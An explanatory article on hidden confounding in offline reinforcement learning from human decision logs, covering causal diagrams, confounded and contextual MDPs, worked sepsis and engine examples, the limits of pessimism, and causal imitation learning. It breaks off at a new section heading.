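# Hidden confounding in offline reinforcement learning from human data, and failure when the hidden variables change at deployment

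## Logged decisions, offline reinforcement learning and hidden common causes

Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for making decisions from a fixed log of past situations, decisions and outcomes, without trying anything out while it learns. Researchers use it where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive, as in medicine and driving. In these fields, the log often records people's decisions. Such a log has hidden confounding when it leaves out something that influenced both the decisions and the outcomes.

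A doctor treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, reads the chart but also looks at the patient, and may treat more aggressively if the patient is grey and drowsy. The chart records the measurements, the treatment and, later, whether the patient survived, but not that the patient looked grey and drowsy. Among patients with similar charts, deaths may well be more common after aggressive treatment, partly because doctors gave it to patients who looked sicker. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses much the same example, with early warning signs and clinical intuition as the unrecorded part.

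A glance at a patient carries information. In *Comparison of systematic triage with clinical assessment in prediction of short-term mortality*, Iversen, Forberg and colleagues (2015) had a phlebotomist (a worker who draws blood) at a Danish hospital sort emergency patients by urgency after a quick look and the main complaint. A trained nurse sorted the same patients with the hospital's formal triage tool. Over 6,383 admissions, the quick assessment predicted death within 30 days better than the formal tool, with an area under the curve of 0.73 against 0.62 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Some of that accuracy came from the main complaint, which a hospital may well record, so the gap doesn't measure the value of appearance alone. But *Modification of the Emergency Severity Index Improves Mortality Prediction in Older Patients* also found that, among patients with vague complaints, adding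 the physician's first impression of how ill someone looked improved the prediction of death. Confounding also requires that doctors treat by appearance, which neither study measured, though they very likely do.

### States, actions, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning usually describes a decision problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$ (such as a patient's recorded measurements). The decision-maker picks an action $a_t$ (such as a dose) and receives a reward $r_t$, a number that scores the result. The world then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends on the current state and action but not on anything earlier.

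A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The discounted return adds up the rewards of an episode, such as one hospital stay, and counts later ones for less by means of a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t$$

The value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on:

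$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big]$$

For the best possible policy, these values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ an action available there:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\big|\, s, a \,\big]$$

In words, the value of a dose is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next dose, averaged over the conditions the patient might be in by then. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2026) presents these definitions along with Q-learning, a classic algorithm. Q-learning starts with a guess at $Q$ and, for each recorded step $(s, a, r, s')$, moves the left side of the equation slightly towards the right. The average on the right is over the rewards and next states that could follow action $a$. An offline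 learner has to estimate that average from the log, and hidden confounding enters at this step.

### Three ways to use a log

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to match the demonstrator, the person or program whose decisions fill the log. The demonstrator's own decision rule is called the behaviour policy, $\pi_b$. Cloning uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the recorded state, and it ignores rewards. When the action is a number, such as a doctor's choice of dose, the usual target is the average action, $\mathbb{E}[a \mid s]$.

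Offline RL also uses the rewards, and aims to do better than the doctor where the logged data support it. To do that, the learner must estimate what actions cause, including actions the doctor rarely took in a given state.

A learner that can act in the environment may use the log as a head start. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, turn a log into extra reward signals that guide a simulated robot while it learns by trial. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, study expert logs that omit a variable the learner sees once it starts to act. Unlike offline learners, these learners can observe what their own actions do, but a misleading log can still slow their learning or lead them to poor actions.

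### The hidden common cause

A hidden confounder is a variable, written $u$ here, that is missing from the log and that affected both the logged action and the later reward or state. In a causal diagram an arrow runs from each cause to its effect:

```
    In the log               When the learner acts

         u                            u
       /   \                            \
      v     v                            v
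      a --> r                      a --> r
```

For readability, the drawing omits the arrows from the recorded state $s$ to $a$ and $r$ on both sides. On the left, the doctor's choice depends on $u$, how the patient looks. On the right, a learner that cannot see $u$ chooses based on $s$ alone, so the arrow from $u$ to $a$ disappears. The arrow from $u$ to $r$ stays because how sick the patient is still affects the reward, whoever picks the dose.

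Each side has its own distribution of rewards. The observational distribution $P(r \mid s, a)$ describes how outcomes go with actions in the log. The interventional distribution $P(r \mid s, do(a))$ describes how outcomes follow when somebody sets the action from outside, whatever the patient looks like. The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and $do(a)$ stands for cutting every arrow into the action and fixing its value, which is what a randomised experiment does physically. Written out for a single decision, the two differ in one factor:

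$$P(r \mid s, a) = \sum_u P(r \mid s, a, u)\, P(u \mid s, a)$$

$$P(r \mid s, do(a)) = \sum_u P(r \mid s, a, u)\, P(u \mid s)$$

The first formula, for $P(r \mid s, a)$, weights ill-looking and well-looking patients by how common they are among patients with this chart who received this treatment. The second, for $P(r \mid s, do(a))$, weights them by how common they are among all patients with this chart. The weights differ because the doctor gave the aggressive treatment mostly to ill-looking patients. Confounding bias is the error from using the first formula in place of the second. More records make the estimate of $P(r \mid s, a)$ more precise but do not reduce this bias, which can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two actions.

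Confounding requires both arrows out of $u$, one to the action and one to the outcome. If the doctor's choice is independent of $u$ given the chart, then $P(u \mid s, a)$ equals $P(u \mid s)$ and the formulas agree. They also agree if $u$ has no effect on the outcome once the chart and the treatment are fixed. For example, a doctor's habit of favouring one of two drugs is an unrecorded cause of the action, but it is a confounder only if it is also related to recovery in some way other than through the choice of drug.

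### The assumption of no unmeasured confounding

Standard offline RL works with the observational distribution throughout. That is correct under an assumption known as no unmeasured confounding: given the recorded state, no unrecorded variable affects both the action and what follows it. The log then yields the quantities that the Bellman equation needs:

$$P(r \mid s, do(a)) = P(r \mid s, a), \qquad P(s' \mid s, do(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a)$$

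Papers on offline RL seldom state the assumption that logged actions depend only on the recorded state. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) point out in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it often enters through the MDP formalism itself. Researchers designed that formalism for a learner who chooses the actions, and such a learner's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, depends only on the state. When somebody else's log replaces the learner's own trials, the notation stays the same and so does the assumption. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, call the problem widely overlooked in offline RL. Shao likewise finds that most of the literature treats offline learning purely as a matter of distribution shift, where a new policy may reach situations the log barely represents.

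The AI Clinician system learned to dose fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) from the records of 96,156 adults with sepsis, using an MDP and 48 variables per patient. Its policy had a higher estimated survival benefit than the clinicians' decisions, and mortality was lowest among patients whose treatment happened to match its advice. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*. They note that such models assume no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true", because a clinician's overall impression of a patient does not reach the record. The favourable results depend on the same assumption, since they come from the same kind of records as the policy. Patients whose treatment matched the system's advice may have had lower mortality because their cases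 were more straightforward.

Caution about rare actions doesn't help much here. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* reports a steroid policy trained with conservative Q-learning, an algorithm that lowers the estimated value of actions with little support in the log. The paper acknowledges that the method cannot remove the confounding left in the data. It is also impossible to tell from the log alone whether the assumption holds. Pace and colleagues construct two small worlds that generate exactly the same log but have different best actions. One has no confounding, and the other has a hidden variable that affects both action and reward. The effect of an action is then not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data, combined with the stated assumptions, would not determine it uniquely.

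### Two formal models

Researchers have mostly studied the problem in two versions, which differ in how long the hidden variable lasts.

In the confounded Markov decision process, the environment draws the hidden variable afresh at every step. Li and colleagues define it by a short loop. At time $t$ the environment draws $u_t$ from a fixed distribution $P(u)$. The demonstrator sees both the state and $u_t$ and acts, and the reward and the next state then depend on all three:

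$$a_t = f_A(s_t, u_t), \qquad r_t = f_R(s_t, a_t, u_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f_S(s_t, a_t, u_t)$$

The log keeps $s_t$, $a_t$ and $r_t$ and drops $u_t$. Another driver's glance at a junction is roughly of this type: it matters for the next second or two and says little about the next junction. Because each $u_t$ is independent of everything before it, a learner gains nothing about the current one by remembering the past. The learner's own problem is in fact an ordinary MDP, whose transition probabilities average over $u$:

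$$P(s' \mid s, do(a)) = \sum_u P(u)\, P(s' \mid s, a, u)$$

The Bellman equation therefore holds in its usual form, provided the learner feeds it these averages. The confounded log supplies different ones.

In the contextual Markov decision process, the environment draws the hidden variable once, at the start of an episode, and keeps it fixed to the end. This variable is the context, written $z$, and a patient's underlying diagnosis is the natural example. In the version of Pace and colleagues, $z$ comes from a distribution $\nu$, the first state may depend on it, and the demonstrator acts by $\pi_b(a \mid s, z)$. Rewards and transitions depend on $z$ too. The probability of a whole logged episode is then an average over contexts:

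$$P(\text{episode}) = \sum_z \nu(z)\, P(s_0 \mid z) \prod_t \pi_b(a_t \mid s_t, z)\, P(r_t \mid s_t, a_t, z)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, z)$$

Here the past does carry information. A patient whose blood pressure is still low after three doses is probably one of the harder cases, and a learner that takes the earlier doses into account can adjust. The current state is therefore no longer a sufficient summary, and a Bellman equation in $s$ alone is generally not exact. Pace and colleagues still look for the best policy that depends only on the current state, which keeps the problem tractable, and note that the approach extends to policies with memory. A separate failure, confounder shift, can occur when $\nu$ changes at deployment, so that the policy is used on patients with a different mix of diagnoses from those in the log.

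Both versions are special cases of a more general model, in which the hidden part of the state evolves by its own dynamics and may respond to actions. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals (2023)* starts from the general model, and Venkatesh and Malikopoulos also let the context change over time. The two special cases are easier to reason about, but a method that works for one can fail for the other.

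### Why human logs are exposed

People notice things that are never recorded. Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit (2024), in *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators*, give the examples of a driver who has made eye contact with another driver and a clinician who has looked the patient over. People also act on what they remember. A driver who saw a cyclist pass behind a parked van slows down, but a log of what was visible at that instant doesn't show why. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats such dependence on the past as natural in human behaviour, and infers that logs made by trained programs may not represent what offline methods will meet in practice. People also have private knowledge, such as what a patient would prefer or can afford. Sometimes a relevant fact was once recorded but is no longer in the data. Tennenholtz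 and colleagues mention privacy rules and production systems whose recorded features keep changing.

A log made by a program need not have this fault, because its owner can know exactly what the program read. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a widely used collection of test data for offline RL, includes many such logs. For one grade of its simulated walking-robot data, Fu and colleagues partly trained an agent, then recorded a million steps of its behaviour. The agent chose each action from the same state vector that the log stores. Linial and colleagues, who build on these robot data, note that the data are free of hidden confounding by construction. Even if the vector lacked something important about the robot, the agent would not have seen it either, so it could not have influenced the action.

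So good scores on those data are weak evidence of how well a method would perform on a doctor's records. D4RL does contain some human demonstrations, 25 per task for a simulated robot hand, as well as logs from maze controllers that store which waypoints they have passed. The logs omit that memory, but the omission is harmless in the narrow sense used here, because the next position in the maze depends only on the present position and the motor command.

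A program's log is protected from hidden confounding when it keeps everything the program read in choosing its actions, but this match is easy to break. Linial and colleagues do so deliberately, either by deleting a variable from the stored observations after the agent has used it or by letting the agent act on its last three observations while the log pairs each action with only the latest one. Li and colleagues use the video game Pong, where the demonstrator sees the whole screen but the opponent is masked out of the learner's copy of the recording. The mismatch can also be unintentional. Juliani and colleagues describe robots that gather data in a well-equipped laboratory and pass it on to robots with fewer sensors.

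## How a hidden variable makes the wrong action look better

An example from Linial and colleagues is small enough to work out by hand. It has one state, so $s$ drops out of the notation. An episode consists of one choice between two actions, $a_0$ and $a_1$, which either succeeds ($r=1$) or fails ($r=0$). A hidden variable $z$ equals 1 in two thirds of episodes and 0 in the rest. The paper gives only the numbers. To fit them to the sepsis ward, let $z=0$ be a patient who looks grey and drowsy and $z=1$ one who looks well, with $a_1$ the aggressive treatment and $a_0$ the mild one. The success rates are:

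| | $z=0$ (looks ill) | $z=1$ (looks well) |
|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ (mild) | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| $a_1$ (aggressive) | 1/4 | 1/2 |

(The paper prints $z=1$ as the condition for the 1/6. This is a slip, since it has already given 1/3 for that case.)

The aggressive treatment is better for both kinds of patient, so it is the right choice whether or not the doctor can see $z$. If a hospital gave everybody the same treatment, the success rates would be

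$$P(r{=}1 \mid do(a_1)) = \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{5}{12} \approx 0.417$$

$$P(r{=}1 \mid do(a_0)) = \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{5}{18} \approx 0.278$$

The demonstrator sees $z$ and chooses $a_1$ when $z=0$ and $a_0$ otherwise. For example, a doctor might give the aggressive treatment only to patients who look ill, thinking it too harsh for those who look well. The log then contains $a_1$ only for ill-looking patients and $a_0$ only for well-looking ones, so the logged success rates are 1/4 for $a_1$ and 1/3 for $a_0$.

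A learner that relies on these rates picks $a_0$ and succeeds 28% of the time, although it could have succeeded 42% of the time. The demonstrator does better than the learner, succeeding 31% of the time. Every record in the log is correct, but the rates are misleading because the aggressive treatment went to the patients with the poorer outlook. More data would only make the estimates of 1/4 and 1/3 more precise.

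### Averaging over a recorded variable

Recording $z$ would not fix this log, because the demonstrator never tried $a_1$ when $z=1$, which holds for two thirds of patients, and never tried $a_0$ when $z=0$. Two of the four cells in the table would stay empty. The success rate of $a_1$ among well-looking patients could be anything from 0 to 1, and the log would be the same.

Now let the demonstrator follow its rule 90% of the time and do the opposite in the other 10%. A log of 1,800 episodes in exactly the expected proportions would contain these successes:

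| | $z=0$ | $z=1$ | All episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | 10 of 60 | 360 of 1,080 | 370 of 1,140 (0.325) |
| $a_1$ | 135 of 540 | 60 of 120 | 195 of 660 (0.295) |

Without the two middle columns the log still misleads, because $a_0$ looks better overall. With them, $a_1$ is ahead in each column, and the true values follow from the adjustment formula:

$$P(r \mid s, do(a)) = \sum_z P(r \mid s, a, z)\, P(z \mid s)$$

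This is the same interventional distribution as before, but we can now compute every term on the right from the log. For $a_1$ it gives $\frac{1200}{1800}\cdot\frac{60}{120} + \frac{600}{1800}\cdot\frac{135}{540} = \frac{5}{12}$, and for $a_0$ it gives $\frac{5}{18}$. The learner needs $z$ in the log to compute these values, but it can act without seeing $z$ because the formula averages over it.

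*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same formula for the next state, under the name backdoor adjustment, and states when it is valid. Together with the state, the recorded variables must account for every common cause of the action and the outcome, and none of them may be a consequence of the action. For example, blood pressure an hour after the dose would be a bad choice, because the dose acts partly through blood pressure and averaging over it would remove that part of the effect.

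The formula also needs overlap, which many papers call positivity. Every action must have some chance of occurring in every combination of state and hidden value that occurs at all:

$$P(a \mid s, z) > 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad P(s, z) > 0$$

*Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data* (Zhu, Yu and Zhang, 2022) imposes a condition of this kind on the demonstrator. The strict rule violates overlap, while the 90% rule satisfies it. Even under the 90% rule, the adjusted figure for $a_1$ depends heavily on just 120 episodes, so its standard error is about 0.031, compared with 0.018 for the misleading raw average.

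Reweighting the log depends on $z$ in the same way. Importance sampling estimates a new policy's value by weighting each logged reward by the new policy's probability of the action divided by the demonstrator's. For the policy "always $a_1$", an analyst who knows $z$ divides the 135 successes by 0.9 and the 60 by 0.1, which gives a total of 750. Dividing that by the 1,800 episodes gives an estimate of 5/12. An analyst without $z$ knows only that the demonstrator chose $a_1$ in 660 of the 1,800 episodes, and the estimate using that probability is again 0.295.

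The log misleads more when the demonstrator's choices track $z$ more closely. If the demonstrator followed its rule 80% of the time, the log would give 0.333 for $a_1$ and 0.315 for $a_0$, which greatly understates the gap but still ranks the better action first. The ranking reverses only above about 84%. At 50%, the choice is independent of $z$, and the log gives the true values. The choices of a learner that gathers its own data are also independent of $z$, because it cannot observe $z$. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) proves in general that observational and interventional probabilities agree for such a learner.

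### How the error spreads through a sequence

With several decisions in a row, a hidden variable can distort two things that the learner estimates: the reward that follows an action, and the next state. Value-learning methods then pass the errors along. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, describe a prototype, fitted-Q evaluation, which estimates the value of a policy $\pi$ by repeated regression. Each round takes the previous estimate $f_{k-1}$ and looks for the function $f$ that minimises, on average over the log,

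$$\big(f(s,a) - r - \gamma f_{k-1}(s', \pi)\big)^2$$

where $f_{k-1}(s',\pi)$ is the previous estimate of the next state's value when $\pi$ picks the action.

Least squares finds a conditional mean, here the mean of $r + \gamma f_{k-1}(s',\pi)$ among logged steps with the same $s$ and $a$. If there is a hidden common cause, the regression still finds this mean, but it is the wrong one. Zhu and colleagues likewise point out that training with the losses of deep Q-learning and related algorithms finds values that are optimal for the log's dynamics, which differ from those the learner will encounter. Learning a model of the environment first and planning inside it has the same problem. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos call ordinary model learning "fundamentally inconsistent" when the context is hidden.

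The error can spread to earlier decisions. Suppose the learner must first choose whether to stop and collect a sure 0.35 or go on to the one-state example and choose between $a_0$ and $a_1$. Nothing is hidden at this first step. Ignoring discounting, going on and then picking $a_1$ is worth 0.417. But a learner trained on the 90% log without seeing $z$ estimates that going on is worth only 0.325, the higher of the two logged rates, so it stops. The Bellman update passes the error back to the first decision even though the data about that decision were sound, and more of those data would not correct it.

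When decisions repeat, the error compounds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* illustrates this with an engine that an operator can keep or replace. Each period the engine has an unrecorded grade, good or bad with equal chance. A low-mileage engine that is kept moves to the high-mileage state with probability 0.3 if its grade is good and 0.7 if it is bad. The operator keeps the engine 25% of the time when the grade is good and 75% of the time when it is bad. Three quarters of the logged "keep" decisions therefore involve a bad grade, and the logged probability that a kept low-mileage engine moves to the high-mileage state is $0.75 \cdot 0.7 + 0.25 \cdot 0.3 = 0.6$. Under a policy that keeps the engine regardless of grade, the probability is 0.5.

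The policy under evaluation keeps the engine at low mileage and replaces it at high mileage. If $p$ is the probability of degrading, the survey's formula for the value of this policy at low mileage is

$$V(\text{low}) = \frac{1 - 0.45\,p}{0.1 + 0.09\,p}$$

This formula assumes a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 for each low-mileage period, and a reward of $-0.5$ for a replacement that restores low mileage. The true value at low mileage is 5.34, but the logged probability gives 4.74, so an error of 0.1 in a single probability produces an error of 0.60 in value. Because $V(\text{high}) = -0.5 + 0.9\,V(\text{low})$, the value at high mileage also falls, from 4.31 to 3.77, although nothing hidden affects the replacement itself. In the survey's simulations of such logs, with 20 runs of 2,000 trajectories each, the average bias was $-0.600$, close to the formula's prediction. Recording the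 grade and averaging over it left a bias of 0.011, within two standard errors of zero.

Here confounding made keeping the engine look worse than it is, but it can also make an action look better. In the survey's other simulation, a shop tends to run promotions when customers' unrecorded mood is good, which is usually when market conditions favour sales anyway. A promotion moves a customer one stage closer to buying with probability 0.615, but the simulation's settings imply a logged rate of about 0.68 at the strongest confounding tested. The resulting error in value grows steadily with the strength of the confounding.

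### Two worlds behind one log

It would be convenient if a careful analyst could detect the bias in the log and subtract it. The two worlds of Pace and colleagues, which share a log but not a best action, rule this out in general. Both are one-step problems with two actions. World 1 has a single context, and the demonstrator picks each action half the time. World 2 has two equally likely contexts, and the demonstrator's choice depends on which one it sees. Here is such a pair, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic:

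| | World 1 | World 2, $z=0$ | World 2, $z=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes | all | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Demonstrator picks $a_1$ | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Success rate of $a_0$ | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Success rate of $a_1$ | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

In World 2, nine tenths of the $a_1$ episodes have $z=0$, so the logged success rate of $a_1$ is $0.9 \cdot 0.45 + 0.1 \cdot 0.95 = 0.50$. For $a_0$ it is $0.1 \cdot 0.15 + 0.9 \cdot 0.65 = 0.60$. Each action makes up half of the log. All of this is the same as in World 1.

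The two worlds differ when someone other than the original decision-maker chooses the action. In World 1, $a_0$ succeeds 60% of the time and $a_1$ 50%, as in the logged data, so $a_0$ is better. In World 2, a policy that ignores $z$ succeeds 40% of the time with $a_0$ and 70% with $a_1$, so $a_1$ is better.

Every possible log is equally probable in both worlds, so no statistical test can favour one of them. Checking predictions on held-out records doesn't help, since a model of either world predicts those records equally well. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes seeing from doing, and the two worlds differ only in doing. Watching this demonstrator gives the same information in both, but the outcomes differ when another policy acts.

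Information from outside the log can distinguish the two worlds. Giving $a_1$ to 100 randomly chosen patients would produce about 50 successes in World 1 and 70 in World 2. Someone who knew that the demonstrator saw only the chart could rule out World 2 without an experiment. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, likewise conclude that an analyst generally needs further causal assumptions or auxiliary information.

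Longer episodes provide somewhat more evidence. If a hidden context lasts for the whole episode, rewards may depend on earlier actions and rewards even when the recorded state is the same. That dependence would rule out a world with no hidden variable and a complete state. It generally would not determine the effect of an action, because several worlds with hidden variables could still fit the data. Pace and colleagues define compatible worlds over whole trajectories for this reason.

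### Partial observability, poor coverage and noise

Other faults in a log also lead to bad policies and are easy to mistake for confounding. The rows below vary the demonstrator in the one-state example to separate these faults from confounding. In every row, $z$ is missing from the log.

| Fault | How the demonstrator chose | Logged rate of $a_0$ | Logged rate of $a_1$ | Effect of more episodes |
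|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Saw $z$, followed its rule 90% of the time | 0.325 | 0.295 | The wrong ranking becomes certain |
| Partial observability | Did not see $z$, tossed a coin | 0.278 | 0.417 | The right ranking becomes certain |
| Poor coverage | Did not see $z$, always chose $a_0$ | 0.278 | no data | None for $a_1$ |
| Sampling noise | Did not see $z$, tossed a coin, only 20 episodes | varies | varies | The error shrinks |

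Partial observability means that the learner does not see the whole state, while confounding also depends on what the demonstrator saw. In the second row, neither the learner nor the demonstrator sees $z$, so the logged rates are correct. Partial observability can still prevent a decision-maker from adapting to $z$. Suppose $a_1$ succeeded with probability 1/10 instead of 1/4 when $z=0$. A decision-maker who saw $z$ would then switch to $a_0$ for those patients and succeed 38.9% of the time overall. One who could not see $z$ would do best by always choosing $a_1$, succeeding 36.7% of the time even with correct estimates.

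Linial and colleagues also made simulated-robot data with partial observability but no confounding, by hiding a variable from both the log and the agent that generated the data. Tennenholtz and colleagues study the reverse case, in which the log is confounded but the learner sees everything once it acts. Memory is a common answer to partial observability, but it does not remove confounding. Pace and colleagues point out that even when the context persists, policies that use the history remain prone to confounding bias, and the distribution shift between the demonstrator and the learner gets worse.

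Coverage describes how well the log represents the states and actions a new policy would visit. Theorists often measure it by the ratio between the new policy's probability of an action and the demonstrator's, which Jiang and Xie require to be finite for importance sampling. In the third row the ratio for $a_1$ is infinite because the demonstrator never took that action, so a learner should treat its value as unknown. The confounded log in the first row has excellent coverage by this measure, since the demonstrator took $a_1$ in more than a third of the episodes and the ratio for "always $a_1$" is only 2.7. Juliani and colleagues describe the absence of hidden confounders as "orthogonal" to coverage. The overlap condition connects the two by requiring coverage when the hidden variable is included in the state. The strict version of the demonstrator's rule violates this condition even though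 both actions are common in the log.

More data reliably removes errors caused by sampling noise. With ten episodes for each action, and actions chosen by coin toss, $a_0$ has more successes than $a_1$ about 18% of the time, by luck. With 900 episodes each, this practically never happens. When the log is confounded, more data makes the wrong choice more likely. Given random logs of 1,800 episodes from the 90% demonstrator, a learner that compares raw averages picks $a_0$ about nine times in ten, and with 180,000 episodes it does so practically every time.

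### Why pessimism about rare actions does not help

Offline RL's usual safeguard is pessimism. In its simplest form, as *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) presents it, the learner picks the action with the highest lower confidence bound:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \big[\hat r(a) - b(a)\big]$$

Here $\hat r(a)$ is the average logged reward of action $a$, and the penalty $b(a)$ shrinks as the number of times $N(a)$ that the log contains the action grows. The rule guards against an action that looks good only because a few lucky trials inflated its average. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen action falls short of the best one by at most

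$$4\sqrt{\frac{C^\star \log(4A/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the size of the log, $A$ is the number of actions, and $C^\star$ is large if the best action is rare in the log. The shortfall goes to zero as the log grows. The proof, however, needs the logged average of each action to approach its true reward, and in a confounded log it approaches something else.

On the 1,800-episode log, a standard penalty is $b(a) = \sqrt{\ln(80)/(2N(a))}$, which gives lower bounds that hold for both actions together with 95% confidence if there is no confounding. The penalty is 0.044 for $a_0$ and 0.058 for $a_1$, so the lower bounds are 0.281 and 0.238. The pessimistic learner therefore also picks $a_0$, and by a wider margin than the raw averages gave, because the demonstrator used $a_0$ more often and its penalty is smaller. The computed lower bound for $a_0$ is even higher than its true success rate of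 0.278. As the log grows, both penalties approach zero and the comparison becomes 0.325 against 0.295.

Pessimism can still help if confounding inflates the estimated value of an action that happens to be rare. But a larger penalty on rare actions doesn't address the cause, because the size of the bias depends on how the demonstrator used $z$, which $N(a)$ doesn't measure. Juliani and colleagues reach the same conclusion about conservative Q-learning. *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (2022) applies pessimism to confounded data, but only after using further observations to correct for the hidden variable. Its penalty then covers the uncertainty in the corrected estimates instead of the logged averages.

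## Imitating a demonstrator who knew more than the learner

Behaviour cloning never estimates what an action is worth, so it has no value estimates for a hidden variable to distort. A clone can still lose reward, because it lacks the information that made the demonstrator's choices good ones. With unlimited data, a clone that sees only the recorded state learns the demonstrator's policy averaged over the hidden variable:

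$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_z \pi_b(a \mid s, z)\, P(z \mid s)$$

In the 1,800-episode log, the demonstrator gave the aggressive treatment in 660 episodes, so the clone gives it to a random 37% of patients. If the treatment is instead a numerical dose, and the doctor gives 8 units to the third of patients who look ill and 2 units to the rest, the clone gives everyone the average, 4 units, which appears nowhere in the log. The weights $P(z \mid s)$ in this average come from the log, so the average is also wrong if the hidden variable is distributed differently at deployment.

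Averaging doesn't always lower the success rate. The demonstrator in that example used $z$ badly, withholding the better treatment from patients who looked well, and succeeded 31.4% of the time. The clone's random mixture succeeded 32.9% of the time.

In the earlier variant where the aggressive treatment succeeds for only 1/10 of ill-looking patients, a demonstrator who chooses correctly by appearance succeeds 38.9% of the time, against 36.7% for the best policy that ignores $z$. A clone of this demonstrator gives the aggressive treatment to two thirds of patients regardless of appearance, and succeeds only 33.7% of the time. Of the 5.2 percentage points between the demonstrator and the clone, 2.2 come from the clone's lack of access to $z$, and 3.0 come from copying how often the demonstrator chose each treatment instead of following the best policy that ignores $z$.

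### When copying is enough

In work first presented in 2020, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, established when a learner can match the demonstrator despite such gaps. Their log contains no rewards, and the learner knows only that the demonstrator performed well. It also has a causal diagram of the situation. They call the demonstrator's reward imitable if the log determines a policy $\pi$ for which

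$$P(r \mid do(\pi)) = P(r)$$

in every world that fits the diagram. Here $P(r)$ is the distribution of the demonstrator's rewards, and $do(\pi)$ means that the learner now chooses the actions by $\pi$.

The easy case is a learner that sees everything the demonstrator's action depended on. Cloning then works, which is the usual justification for it. For the general case, let $\mathcal{G}_{\underline{a}}$ be the diagram with every arrow out of the action deleted. The reward is imitable if and only if the learner has access to some set of recorded variables $C$ for which

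$$(r \perp a \mid C) \ \text{ in } \ \mathcal{G}_{\underline{a}}$$

that is, the action and the reward are independent given $C$ in the cut diagram. Deleting the arrows removes the action's own effect on the reward. Any association that remains comes from common causes, and $C$ has to account for all of it. The imitating policy is then $P(a \mid C)$, which ordinary cloning can learn.

The sepsis ward fails this test because, after the cut, the patient's appearance still connects the treatment to recovery, and nothing in the chart blocks that connection. If appearance swayed the doctor but was unrelated to recovery given the chart, the ward would pass. The clone would still treat some patients differently from the doctor, but its results would be as good as the doctor's.

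Zhang and colleagues use an example from highway driving to show how large the loss can be. Drones film the traffic from above, so they miss the tail light of the car in front, which the demonstrator uses to decide when to accelerate. When every variable is reduced to 0 or 1, the demonstrator always earns a reward of 1, while a clone that perfectly reproduces the recorded behaviour earns 0.5 on average. No policy that ignores the light can do better in this example.

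A missing variable can also be harmless. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a driver who reacts to car horns that the learner cannot hear. If cameras show the cars ahead, behind and to the side, the learner can get the same information from their positions, and a clone matches the driver. Without the side camera, every policy scores 0.5, while the driver scores 1.

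Giving the clone every recorded variable can make it worse. In a test that Zhang and colleagues built on drone recordings of highways, the driver reacts to the hidden tail light, the reward depends on the weather, and the braking of a car to the left depends on both. A clone that used only the speed of the car in front reproduced the demonstrator's reward distribution almost exactly, at a distance of 0.0018 (0 is a perfect match). A clone that also used the left-hand car's braking was off by 0.2937. Because that braking depends partly on the weather, the second clone's speed varied with the weather in a way the driver's did not.

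If the criterion fails, no single method works in every world that fits the diagram. The learner may still be able to use the probabilities in a particular log to find a policy that works, as *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) also notes. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the demonstrator succeeds 82% of the time, while plain behavioral cloning would succeed about 70% of the time. The log records an intermediate variable that carries the action's entire effect, so the learner can calculate that always taking one particular action also succeeds 82% of the time.

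### Several decisions in a row

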